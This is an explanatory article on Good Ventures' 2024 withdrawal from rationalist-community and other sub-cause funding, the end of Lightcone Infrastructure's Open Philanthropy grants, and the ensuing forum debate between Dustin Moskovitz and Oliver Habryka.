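# Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawal from rationalist-community grants and the end of Lightcone's Open Philanthropy funding

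## Who the parties are and how the money reached Lightcone

In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas. These turned out to include work tied to the rationalist community, a loose network of people who write about reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence. The decision ended a series of grants to Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs the community's main website, LessWrong, and a conference campus, Lighthaven. Staff at a separate organisation, Open Philanthropy, had found the grants and recommended them to Good Ventures. Part of the argument that followed was about how far the donors should have left such choices to those staff.

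### The donors and their adviser

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later Asana, a work-management software company that he led until 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's biography page, *Dustin Moskovitz*. Tuna was a Wall Street Journal reporter when they met. They started Good Ventures in 2011 to give away the vast majority of their wealth, and Tuna took the lead, interviewing hundreds of people about where money could do the most good. In *Our Story*, Moskovitz and Tuna call an early conversation with Holden Karnofsky a turning point. Karnofsky worked at GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few to donors. He told the couple how easily iodised salt prevents a leading cause of intellectual disability, and they wondered how many other problems were as easy to solve.

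Open Philanthropy began as GiveWell Labs, a project inside GiveWell that Karnofsky and Alexander Berger helped to found, and became independent in 2017. Karnofsky ran it first, and Berger has been its sole chief executive since July 2023. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly because many outsiders treated Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as the same thing. That view had some basis, since the organisation had operated for most of its history "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025).

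Good Ventures has no full-time staff. In 2023, by its own count, it funded $575 million of grants that Open Philanthropy recommended and only about $4 million in other areas that interested the foundation. Open Philanthropy in turn depended on Tuna and Moskovitz, who supplied most of the money it directed and also covered its operating costs. Both sat on the boards of the two legal entities that employ most of Open Philanthropy's staff, and Tuna chaired each board, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*.

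### How a grant was made, and where the donors could say no

According to Open Philanthropy's description of its grantmaking process, there was usually no application form. An investigator, often the programme officer for the field, started with a call of about an hour and then worked with the prospective grantee on activities, budget and likely difficulties. This typically took one to three months. If the investigator found the case strong, they wrote it up for senior leadership, who discussed it and decided whether to give "conditional approval", generally within a week or two and without hearing from the grantee again.

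The grants team then collected the paperwork, and Open Philanthropy sent a formal recommendation to whichever body held the money, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That body carried out legal checks, made its own decision and, if it approved, paid the grant. In 2023, the median wait between conditional approval and payment was 25 days for American nonprofits other than universities. Each grant ran for a fixed term, and a grantee that wanted more money when it ended went through another investigation.

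On paper, then, the donors could refuse a grant only at the last step, and they hardly ever did. Of more than 3,500 grants that Open Philanthropy had formally recommended, over 99.5 percent went through, and most of the rest fell away because the grantee asked to cancel. That rate understates the donors' influence, because they had ways of shaping the choice long before a recommendation reached them.

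Berger (2024) recalls in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that in the early days the approval process was simply an email to Tuna. Programme officers later got more discretion. An early version of Open Philanthropy's rules required that at least 90 percent of an officer's grantmaking be of a kind that "Holden and Cari" could easily imagine supporting if they knew more about it. The rest was up to the officer, subject to basic checks for risk to the organisation. In the later wording, in Open Philanthropy's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, "senior staff" replaces the two names. The early rule made a donor's likely opinion part of the internal review, at a stage where a doubtful grant could be dropped without anyone formally refusing it.

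Officers' guesses about what the donor would approve were a subtler pressure. An essay on the Open Philanthropy site describes this as a general weakness of philanthropy. A wealthy family gives away a great deal of money, usually without deep knowledge of the causes or the time to acquire it, and there is seldom a quick way to tell whether a grant is working. Staff therefore drift towards recommending whatever they can easily get past the donor. A funder can also leave a field without vetoing anything, by letting its current grants run out and telling its adviser not to investigate new ones.

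This mattered because organisations working on catastrophic risks from AI had very few other funders to try. In the comments under Berger's *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), the forum post that carried the June announcement, Moskovitz argued that his "apparent power comes from not having alternate funding sources" and not from any structural control over Open Philanthropy. He said he had a vote on the board but not a controlling one, and would have been happy to give it up. He added that his point held only for the "weird" causes, since other donors had joined in elsewhere. That seems broadly right. Donors besides Good Ventures gave over $100 million through the organisation in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), but its work with other donors began in earnest with a joint fund for reducing lead poisoning, which was no help to Lightcone.

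### LessWrong, Lighthaven and the community around them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a place to discuss how people can reason and make decisions better. He and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute stopped maintaining it around 2012. Oliver Habryka, who now leads Lightcone, says the site was "basically dead" by 2016. He rebuilt the software from scratch and relaunched the site in late 2017. This account, like most of what follows about Lightcone's work, comes from his fundraising appeal on Manifund, a website where projects ask for charitable money.

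The rationalist community is roughly the set of people and organisations that grew up around LessWrong. It overlaps heavily with effective altruism and AI safety. Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to stop advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. The three groups share people, buildings and code. The Effective Altruism Forum, for example, runs on software that Habryka's team wrote. In 2018 the team also opened the AI Alignment Forum, a section of LessWrong for technical research on making AI systems do what their designers intend. But many effective altruists care mainly about malaria or farm animals and have no particular tie to LessWrong, and LessWrong also carries essays on other subjects, such as factory safety and the workings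 of the brain.

While raising money, Habryka wrote that the vast majority of public thinking about existential risk from AI took place on these websites, especially before 2022, and that "basically everyone" now working on the problem has been influenced by them. His testimonials come from respected people in the field, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who credits a LessWrong post with helping to bring him to the research agenda he took up, and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. They are good evidence that some leading researchers learned important things on LessWrong, but much weaker evidence that the websites influenced nearly everyone in the field.

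From 2021 the team also provided physical space. It opened the Lightcone Offices, a shared workplace for effective altruist organisations and people working on existential risk, but established researchers there reported feeling overwhelmed by newcomers whenever a training programme was running. Lighthaven, a former hotel of about 35,000 square feet, was partly a response to this problem. Lightcone bought it with a loan from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and then renovated it. Its separate buildings surround a courtyard, so a conference or fellowship can occupy one part while resident researchers keep working in another. Its early guests included three cohorts of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Manifest, a conference about forecasting.

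Habryka writes that since early 2021 Lightcone has taken responsibility for the success of the whole community of alignment researchers, rationalists and effective altruists, and has looked for important work that nobody else was doing. This work included investigating people and organisations it suspected of harming others. Lightcone's funders were therefore paying for a website and also, to some extent, for Habryka's judgement about what the community needed.

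### What Open Philanthropy paid for, 2020 to 2022

Open Philanthropy had backed rationalist organisations before it backed LessWrong. One was the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on avoiding cognitive biases and was for years Lightcone's fiscal sponsor, meaning that Lightcone operated under its legal and charitable status. An early grant to the Center came to $1,035,000 over two years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, the main attraction of the workshops was that they introduced people to effective altruism or strengthened their connections with it. Better reasoning was a secondary benefit. Open Philanthropy's grants list shows a further $1 million in 2018 and $375,000 in 2020.

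LessWrong received $300,000 in April 2020, according to Good Ventures' *LessWrong — General Support* (2020). Claire Zabel investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy. It was for general support, meaning the money was not tied to one project, and the stated purpose covered both LessWrong and the team's work on "other rationalist and effective altruism community websites and projects". LessWrong received another $460,000 in May 2021 for an identically worded purpose, according to Good Ventures' *LessWrong — General Support (2021)* (2021).

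Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* confirms the next award, two grants totalling $4.5 million over two years, again for general support. It describes Lightcone's projects as concerning "improving human rationality and the long-term future" and gives the Lightcone Offices and the LessWrong forum as examples. Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure — General Support (2023)* (2023), which records a smaller award a year later, dates the $4.5 million award to September 2022. At $2.25 million a year, Lightcone was getting nearly five times what LessWrong had received in 2021. The three awards together come to $5.26 million.

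Open Philanthropy's website lists the 2022 money under growing the community of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risks, while Good Ventures' website lists it under "growing and empowering the EA community". The headings probably differ because Open Philanthropy renamed several of its programmes around then. Neither heading mentions rationality. Lightcone qualified because Open Philanthropy's staff thought a healthy rationalist community would help with other goals, and a donor could easily come to disagree with that judgement.

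### One funder instead of two

The large grant came near the end of an expansion. Open Philanthropy recommended roughly $400 million in 2021 and over $650 million in 2022, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. In 2023 the figure passed $750 million, and over those two years the staff more than doubled, to about 110. But much of the wealth behind the giving was in shares of Meta, Facebook's parent company, and the available assets fell by about half during 2022 before regaining half of the loss.

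The FTX Future Fund was also a very large donor for a while. It gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and supported some of the same organisations as Open Philanthropy, including Lightcone. In November 2022 FTX collapsed amid fraud. Grantees who had planned around the Future Fund's promises found that the money would not come, or that they might have to return what they had already received. Lightcone later reached a settlement over its FTX grants.

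According to Berger, Open Philanthropy's staff had expected the Future Fund eventually to give tens of billions of dollars towards reducing catastrophic risks. After FTX collapsed, their estimate of all future philanthropic money for the field fell by more than half. They assume by default that returns to spending are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of a field's budget adds the same amount of good, so halving the total doubles the value of the next dollar. On this reasoning, Open Philanthropy lifted a pause on new commitments in early 2023 and planned to increase its spending on catastrophic risks, the budget from which Lightcone drew. It also raised its standards, to avoid what Berger calls the "rashness and profligacy" of some giving in the FTX years.

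The collapse also left the field heavily dependent on a single donor. In the June 2024 thread, Habryka held Open Philanthropy largely responsible for how centralised the funding had become. He had worked on two programmes meant to bring in more funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Tallinn, and Lightspeed Grants, which Lightcone ran. He said that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund them and that its staff had discouraged him from working on them. Another commenter doubted that funding them would have helped, because Tallinn was already giving and a programme dependent on Open Philanthropy's money is hardly an independent source. Habryka answered that he had wanted money only for development and running costs, to build something that new donors could use. Moskovitz, replying to Habryka, did not contest the main complaint. He said that valuable time had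 been lost and accepted "a good deal of responsibility". He explained that when FTX appeared "it felt like plurality was happening", and that he became fixated on plurality again once FTX had gone.

Open Philanthropy's leadership changed over the same months. *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* explains that when Berger became co-chief executive in 2021, he already led most of the work on causes with verifiable results within a lifetime, while Karnofsky concentrated on the very long-run future. Lightcone's grants fell on Karnofsky's side. In March 2023 Karnofsky went on leave to work directly on AI safety, and that July he made the handover to Berger permanent in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2023). He stayed on as director of AI strategy until 29 April 2024, when he left for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

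In March 2024 Berger wrote that he was working with Tuna and Moskovitz more than he had in the past, and that Tuna in particular had more appetite to engage. He said some decisions that staff would recently have made on their own would now reflect the couple's input. Open Philanthropy, he wrote, did "not ultimately control the distribution of Cari and Dustin's personal resources", but he expected the donors to keep showing his staff an appropriate level of deference. Good Ventures announced its withdrawal three months later.

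## What Good Ventures decided in June 2024 and how the rule worked

Good Ventures announced the decision in a three-paragraph statement on its website, titled *An update from Good Ventures*. On 14 June 2024 Berger shared it under the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum and added notes on what it would mean for Open Philanthropy.

Good Ventures said in the statement that it still planned to increase its giving in its existing focus areas. It would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that together made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. By default, it would not enter new causes in the near term. It had already notified the immediately affected grantees, and it apologised to them and said the decision did not reflect the value of their work. It also wrote that the decision was "made by Good Ventures and not by the staff of Open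 Philanthropy".

Berger, too, apologised for the "negative surprise" and for Open Philanthropy's part in failing to anticipate it. He wrote that his staff would set a higher bar for any grant that might take up the donors' limited time and attention, so they would face more constraints even in the areas Good Ventures was keeping. He called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk and invited other donors to get in touch.

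### What the percentages measure

Both ceilings are shares of Good Ventures' own giving. Good Ventures gave $575 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2023, and 5 percent of that is a little under $29 million. Lightcone's 2022 award was $2.25 million a year, or about 0.4 percent of the 2023 total. A dozen organisations could each lose that much and the total would still be under the 5 percent ceiling.

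The effect on a field depends on how much of its money came from Good Ventures, which the percentages don't show. Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that funds and conducts research on wild animal welfare, was receiving about $2 million a year through Open Philanthropy, roughly half its budget. Open Philanthropy confirmed that it would pay out the rest of a $6 million grant running to June 2026, but Wild Animal Initiative still planned to cut its grants to outside researchers from $2,000,000 to $670,000. The Shrimp Welfare Project, which works on the humane slaughter of farmed shrimp, depended on Open Philanthropy for 80 to 90 percent of its funding.

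The percentages also cover only existing grantmaking, so the 5 percent doesn't include refusals to enter new fields or funding increases that never happened. For example, Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore research on digital minds, meaning whether AI systems or other software could have interests that matter morally. Wild Animal Initiative had expected Open Philanthropy to maintain or slightly increase its support and to start funding new projects, perhaps including a field trial of fertility control for city rats.

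There is no particular reason to doubt the ceilings, which are good evidence that Good Ventures was not abandoning AI safety or farm animals but do little to show that the damage was small.

### Which areas it left

Neither announcement included a list. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, Toby Tremlett (2024) noted in November 2024 that there was still no public list and asked grantees to describe their losses. Their answers, together with comments from the donor and his adviser's staff, allow a fairly good reconstruction.

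Good Ventures itself confirmed that it was leaving wild animal welfare. In July 2024 it gave $200,000 to a university programme on the subject and described the award, in *New York University — Wild Animal Welfare Program (2024)*, as an "exit grant", a last payment that gives a grantee time to adjust. In his June post, Berger confirmed that digital minds was also excluded, giving it as an example of a new area that Good Ventures did not plan to fund. Neither announcement named any other area.

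The evidence that Good Ventures stopped funding invertebrate work comes mainly from grantees. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reported in Tremlett's thread that Good Ventures had stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. It said funding in these areas had supported much of its work over the previous 18 months, including publications on shrimp and farmed insects. According to Wild Animal Initiative's *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, Rethink Priorities' wild animal programme had not been receiving Open Philanthropy money for wild animal work, so Rethink Priorities probably lost mostly invertebrate funding. Rethink Priorities also believed it had lost significant funding for work on digital sentience, but it called this estimate speculative. Moskovitz nearly confirmed the invertebrate exit in the June thread. He gave insect welfare as an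 example of work he had thought about for a long time without being convinced, and said he would much prefer that someone who felt strongly about it took over.

"Rationality community building" is Habryka's phrase, and neither announcement uses it. But the exit is well supported, because Moskovitz discussed it openly with Habryka. Moskovitz said that the rationality community should look for funders who believed more sincerely in its way of doing things, and that he no longer wanted to be responsible for it.

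Habryka's list also includes human genetic engineering and reproductive technology. Another forum user mentioned gene editing without giving a source, so it is the least certain entry. Leaf, which works with teenagers, reported that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding community building aimed at high-school students or minors. This cut probably doesn't belong on the list, because Leaf described it as Open Philanthropy's policy and did not attribute it to Good Ventures.

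The political exclusion caused the most confusion. Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work". Zachary Robinson, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied only "This is false" in Tremlett's thread, and Habryka complained that he had offered no evidence. Habryka then gave a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants to OpenAI's o1-preview model, which found none to right-of-centre American policy groups. Prompted by another user, he asked the same model to find left-of-centre policy work. It picked out 11 of 151 grants, including ones for a farm animal welfare benchmark and an effort to win Japanese support for eliminating neglected tropical diseases. The model evidently counted causes that appeal to left-wing people as left-wing policy, so the comparison is not very informative.

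The best evidence comes from Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy and posted as lukeprog. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), he wrote that Good Ventures had told his team "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He called the boundaries fuzzy and said they were far from what Habryka had described. Good Ventures did fund work that engaged Republicans, such as the Horizon fellowship, which places people in congressional offices of both parties. So Good Ventures did exclude some right-of-center advocacy, but less than Habryka claimed.

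### Leaving an area or excluding an organisation

Suppose an organisation researches both AI safety and digital minds. If a funder exits digital minds as an area, it stops funding that work but can still fund the safety research. If it instead excludes organisations connected with digital minds, it funds neither, however good the safety research is. Most people reading that Good Ventures would "exit a handful of sub-causes" would expect the first policy.

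Habryka said that Lightcone had met the harsher one. He wrote in the June thread that it "obviously works on AI Safety", but apparently not in a way that Open Philanthropy could now fund. He concluded from an email and from what he had heard from others that Good Ventures was "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions", which he distinguished from having fewer priorities. He later wrote that several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed this, and that they could not really fund an organisation that did any work in the listed areas, though they might make an exception if such work was only a small fraction of what it did.

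Those staff members are unnamed, and the account comes from Habryka. Besides Lightcone, he named rationality and AI safety groups in the Czech Republic and two summer programmes, SPARC and ESPR. The summer programmes teach teenagers, so the policy on minors that Leaf reported could explain their loss of funding just as well. Rethink Priorities described losing money for particular subjects but did not report a complete cut-off. Good Ventures may therefore have applied the rule much more strictly to some organisations than to others.

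If Habryka was right about the rule, it affected more than the grants it ended. An organisation with a million dollars for safety research would be foolish to risk it all by starting a $50,000 project on digital minds. Habryka said several organisations had told him they had received strong hints to this effect.

Moskovitz defended the rule's breadth. "We started by trying to take a scalpel to the problem", he wrote, but he found that his impressions of a grant when he approved it were a poor guide to whether he would later object to the outcome. He concluded that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed" to remove enough of the areas that were causing him trouble. He also thought Habryka had accused him of lying. Habryka replied that he had not meant that, and that Moskovitz's summary seemed reasonable, although the announcement should have made "the more blacklist nature of this new policy"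 clearer. By the end of the exchange they largely agreed about what Good Ventures had done but still disagreed about whether the decision was right.

Later in 2024 Habryka described in a LessWrong comment how far he thought the exclusions reached. He said he was speculating but was "quite confident of the broad trends". He thought several organisations could no longer get money on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, including Lightcone, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for work on catastrophic risks. He also listed the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and about ten other people. He could not think of anyone still able to get funding whom he would credit with creating or shaping the fields of AI safety or rationality.

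Habryka then added several corrections. Two research groups, the Alignment Research Center and METR, had mostly been avoiding Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest. FAR AI and AI Impacts, which he thought were good, had received some fairly recently. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, and the researcher Carl Shulman could very likely get funding. Habryka also explained that by "unable to get funding" he meant unable to get it for the work the person considers most important. This weakens the claim a good deal, since few researchers can persuade a particular foundation to fund exactly the work they consider most important.

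Another commenter called the claim about the field's founders "obviously false", because many of them now worked at AI companies or in government and did not need grants. Muehlhauser wrote more generally that most of the guesses he had seen about why Open Philanthropy had declined something were wrong. Habryka's comment mixes organisations that had lost support with people who, as far as anyone knows, had not applied, so it is better evidence of what a well-connected grantee believed than of what Good Ventures had decided about each person or organisation.

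### The dispute over candour

Forum users began asking for the list almost immediately. Without it, a donor who cared about shrimp could not tell from the announcements that shrimp charities were about to need money. Jason, a forum user, later made the same argument about right-of-centre policy. He thought Good Ventures was entitled to decline such work, but that a funder this important to a field should say so, because people choose careers based on what they expect it to support. Muehlhauser's original post had called right-of-centre AI policy work urgent and neglected, and said that his team regularly recommended it to "several funders". It did not mention that Good Ventures would not fund some of it, which Muehlhauser added only after Jason asked.

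Moskovitz said he was deliberately withholding details. He wrote that any further information became "additional attack surface area" and that he would "choose to be less legible instead". He later explained that he meant attacks from effective altruists who wanted to argue over every boundary. Some grantees may also have preferred silence. The Navigation Fund, a newer foundation, made a non-binding commitment to support, through the end of 2026, the recurring grantees that Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme had to drop. According to a comment under *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, the fund did not publish their names because at least one charity thought being named would harm its reputation.

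Others complained about short notice. One commenter compared the exits to a mass layoff. American law requires more warning for mass layoffs than for single dismissals because many people start looking for work at once. Charities that lose the same funder similarly turn to the same few remaining donors at once. The known terms for animal groups were fairly generous, with two years left on Wild Animal Initiative's grant and an exit grant for the New York University programme.

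Berger rejected the suggestion that Open Philanthropy had dropped these areas along with Good Ventures. He said it was open to working on them with any new funder and that he had "(twice!)" invited donors to come forward in his post. But the post named only digital minds, and one anonymous commenter reported hearing that staff had been told "we are not doing XYZ anymore", with no suggestion that they look for other money. In November, Muehlhauser reported that his colleagues working on catastrophic risks had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors in the past year, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had recently left.

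It was less clear whether Open Philanthropy's staff could still recommend the grants they thought best. Berger said individual staff members had always needed approval and would now face "somewhat more constraints". He acknowledged that Good Ventures had not deferred to Open Philanthropy on the costs and benefits of this decision. Habryka said that staff, if surveyed, would say they expected "a huge shift" and the loss of a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Someone replied that "non-trivial" was accurate but "huge" was a judgement call. Moskovitz was blunter, writing that "of course it is true right now" because the staff had nobody else to refer those grants to.

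In the 2025 podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Habryka added that even a good project had to pose an obviously low risk to the donors' reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response.

How much this mattered depended on how much money from other donors the staff could direct. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures provided at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was wrong, and on raw totals he was right. Other donors gave $100 million or more in 2024, which is about one-seventh of the total if Good Ventures gave the $600 million that Habryka assumed. But Habryka's figure was meant to exclude money that those donors would have given anyway, and nobody has published an estimate of that amount.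 The total also doesn't show how much went to the areas that Good Ventures had left.

### What reopened in October 2025

On 1 October 2025 Berger added an update to his original post, saying that Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, and proposals in "a couple other smaller areas", such as macrostrategy, the study of how large-scale choices shape humanity's long-run future. It would decide case by case for the time being on everything except digital minds. Berger did not consider this a huge change in practice, because Open Philanthropy was by then working more with other donors.

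He did not mention rationality community building, wild animals or invertebrates. In its appeal for 2026 donations, Wild Animal Initiative (2025) still described Open Philanthropy as leaving its field.

Money from other donors kept growing, and more than doubled in 2025 to over $200 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. In 2026 a different organisation ran an open call for researchers on digital minds, with a July deadline (Longview Philanthropy, *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, 2026). As of early December 2026, neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving appears to have announced a return to rationality community building.

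## Why Moskovitz said he withdrew, and the replies

Good Ventures explained the exits briefly in its June 2024 statement, saying it wanted "a more manageable number of strategies" that its leaders believed in and had the time and energy for. Moskovitz gave a much longer explanation in the comments under Berger's post, mostly in reply to Habryka.

Moskovitz has since deleted his forum account, so his comments now appear as anonymous, as do some by other people. A saved copy of his profile page confirms that he wrote several of the most important ones. Most of the others are identifiable from context, because the writer discusses his own grants or people reply to him by name. After several readers had reduced his reasons to a fear of bad publicity, he asked readers to quote him instead of paraphrasing.

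### Attention and conviction

Moskovitz's most general reason was that money was no longer his scarcest resource. Funding an area also required "energy, attention, stress, political influence", which he called "more finite than capital". He said he had not foreseen this while his giving was expanding, and that he "deferred for a really long time, until it became too much". He was willing to bear some of these burdens. For example, his national political work made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in it.

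One commenter said this made no sense without more detail, and asked why research on digital minds would take more of the donors' time than technical AI safety. The commenter suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism for not believing in the work. Another asked why Good Ventures, which had successfully outsourced much of its grantmaking to Open Philanthropy, couldn't outsource these burdens too.

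The explanation makes more sense if Moskovitz's attention went into answering for grants after they were made. Open Philanthropy's staff could investigate a shrimp charity, but they couldn't stop people from asking him why he was paying for it. Answering for a small grant probably doesn't take much less attention than answering for a large one, so a donor short of attention has good reason to drop small areas first. Moskovitz said something similar about insect welfare, that it didn't cost much but there were more and more small areas like it.

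He also said that Good Ventures had looked for areas that combined "low conviction + highest pain potential". He said he still generally believed the areas were all valuable in expectation, but that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community "even if it seems to have positive EV". EV, or expected value, is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their likelihood. With insects, he worried that the same money and effort could go to chickens, cows or pigs.

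An animal advocate in the thread replied that effective altruists had found their best opportunities, such as stunning shrimp before slaughter, by taking strange ideas seriously. Other animal groups were already pursuing less strange ideas, such as corporate campaigns for chickens, when effective altruists began funding the work. If so, a donor who avoids strange ideas will mostly fund work that somebody else would have paid for. This is a good argument that someone should fund shrimp welfare, and Moskovitz agreed, but he didn't want to fund it himself.

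### Responsibility for what the money supports

Moskovitz objected that everyone else had framed the debate around reputation, when he cared about "where I believe my responsibility lies". He said he was tired of seeing somebody he loathed get a platform, "only to discover I paid for the platform".

He had described the ethics behind this in an earlier Medium essay, *Works in Progress*. Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, gave him "an intellectual North Star". But he wrote that it was often little help in uncertain situations, and that from day to day he relied on something more like virtue ethics and on fixed limits, such as obeying the law without working out each time whether breaking it would do more good. He also warned against overconfidence among effective altruists, with Bankman-Fried as an example. A donor with these views can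 refuse to fund something he expects to do good on balance without contradicting himself.

Habryka answered that leaving is also an act with consequences. He wrote that someone who runs a place for open discussion will almost always end up hosting people he finds despicable, and that he had found many people on LessWrong despicable himself. He saw his job as letting others form their own view of them. He thought a funder who puts millions into growing AI safety, while neglecting the institutions that let the field argue sanely, is responsible for what follows. He compared such a funder to a manager who hires too many people, ignores training and culture, and then watches the new staff ruin the company.

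This is a serious objection to the idea that Moskovitz could end his responsibility by withdrawing, but it doesn't show that he had to keep paying for work he disliked. Moskovitz replied that he had never expected to live up to Habryka's values and was "only trying to get back into integrity with my own".

### Distrust of Open Philanthropy's judgement

Habryka proposed that Moskovitz let Open Philanthropy decide whether Lightcone's work reduced the risk from AI, or evaluate it himself if he had time. Moskovitz replied that time was the problem. He said he had disagreed with grant outcomes too often to trust people by default, and added, "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either."

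Moskovitz didn't say which outcomes he meant, so nobody could check whether they were typical. One sympathetic commenter guessed that Open Philanthropy had focused too narrowly on finding the best individual grants and taken too little responsibility for how its money changed what people in a field were trying to do. That would have left the donors to worry about those effects.

Habryka distrusted Open Philanthropy too, but for nearly opposite reasons. He thought it could have done much more to prevent or limit the damage from FTX, and that the people who had done most for the movement's reputation after the collapse were now the ones losing funding. He called the combined portfolio of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures "quite bad for the world", but predicted that most readers would disagree. In the LessWrong discussion of the 2025 podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*,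 he guessed that Open Philanthropy would be good for the world if Karnofsky still ran it.

Habryka also expected the new arrangement to make the staff's judgement worse. In a reply to Muehlhauser, he argued that Open Philanthropy has to stay "in-sync" with its main donor, so its estimates will become less accurate wherever the donor has strong opinions related to reputation. This is plausible, because staff can easily drift towards what a donor will approve, but Habryka gave no example of an estimate that had changed for this reason.

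### The objection to decoupling

Decoupling means judging a claim or a piece of work apart from its associations and its author's other views. A decoupler will read a good statistics paper by someone with repugnant politics and discuss only the statistics. Rationalists tend to consider this a virtue.

Moskovitz said he agreed with the ideal of intellectual integrity as Habryka described it, but not with how the community practised it. He said it had come to seem like "a kind of purity test", in which people with the most fringe opinions were welcome as long as they held at least one true, contrarian view. When another commenter said that LessWrong was no edgier than the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz replied that rationalists were "the force that actively makes room for it", even in spaces where they were guests. He wrote that he could choose "whether I fuel it", even though he couldn't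 choose the norms of effective altruism.

Habryka thought this misdescribed the community. He said that declining to dismiss someone on one topic because of their opinions on another was very different from welcoming them into the community, and that rationalists were extremely selective about whom they gave lasting respect. He wanted Good Ventures to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk. He argued that if the community's norms were as harmful as Moskovitz believed, the harm would show up in its results.

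Habryka and Moskovitz were partly talking about different things. Habryka was describing whom rationalists respect, while Moskovitz was complaining about whom they make room for. A conference can give a speaker an audience even if nobody there comes to admire the speaker, so Habryka could be right about respect without having answered Moskovitz's complaint.

### Do unusual ideas attract donors or drive them away?

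Habryka thought the withdrawal would work against even Moskovitz's own goal of bringing in more donors. Habryka said that a very substantial part of the money from other donors existed because of the "weirder" work. He named Tallinn and two cryptocurrency founders, Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum and Jed McCaleb of Stellar. He said they had come to the field partly through places like LessWrong and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and through open investigation of subjects like wild animal suffering, decision theory and mind uploading.

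He also argued more generally that someone who follows arguments wherever they lead will, over a career, almost always reach some conclusions that other people shun, and that if funding depends on avoiding those conclusions, the field will miss the ones that are true. He thought AI risk was too complicated for a funder to "enshrine what conclusions people are allowed to reach". Moskovitz accepted part of this. He trusted Habryka's reading of the mood among Open Philanthropy's staff and conceded that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", an effect he said he hadn't intended and would try to reduce.

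Moskovitz doubted that Tallinn, Buterin and McCaleb would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy, calling the idea "pretty counterintuitive", and suggested that a different approach might have built a much larger coalition. From what he had seen, the movement was becoming less appealing to other funders. He suggested that Habryka treat the episode as evidence about how attractive his own ideas were, instead of concluding that "it is the constituents who are wrong". Habryka agreed that some update of that kind was appropriate.

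Neither of them quoted any of the three donors. Habryka's claim is plausible for donors who already care about unusual ideas, but it has little bearing on the people Moskovitz was worried about, the wealthy people who looked at the movement and decided against it. Moskovitz thought finding funders who shared its norms would make the rationalist community "more coherent and robust", and that it didn't need to be inextricably linked to everything else Open Philanthropy and effective altruism do.

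### How much of it was reputation

The dispute began when Habryka wrote that Moskovitz and Tuna probably had strong opinions about things that hurt their public reputation, "or are generally 'weird' in a way that might impose more costs" on them. Moskovitz replied that this was "basically right", except that the costs also fell on the movement. He gave the example of digital minds, which he thought could lead people to assume that AI safety worries were about conscious machines turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films.

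Moskovitz later crossed out that part of his comment because readers had "universally misunderstood" what he thought he was affirming. He said he had read the words after "or" as extending the point beyond reputation, and elsewhere he called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame". Habryka said that he, too, had meant something broader than publicity.

Moskovitz never denied that reputation mattered. He wrote that he couldn't separate himself from responsibility for his grantees, "reputationally or otherwise". When a commenter pointed out that most of the previous year's bad press had been about work he would go on funding, he answered that he came from "the 'less is less' school of PR". The commenter's point still counts against the view that publicity explains the whole list of cuts, because a funder who only wanted to avoid bad headlines would have had more reason to cut AI risk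 than work on shrimp.

Habryka later gave a simpler account. According to the summary of the episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, he mainly claimed that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. The hosts called the episode "pretty one sided" and said Habryka was unhappy about that too. They read Open Philanthropy's written response aloud at the end.

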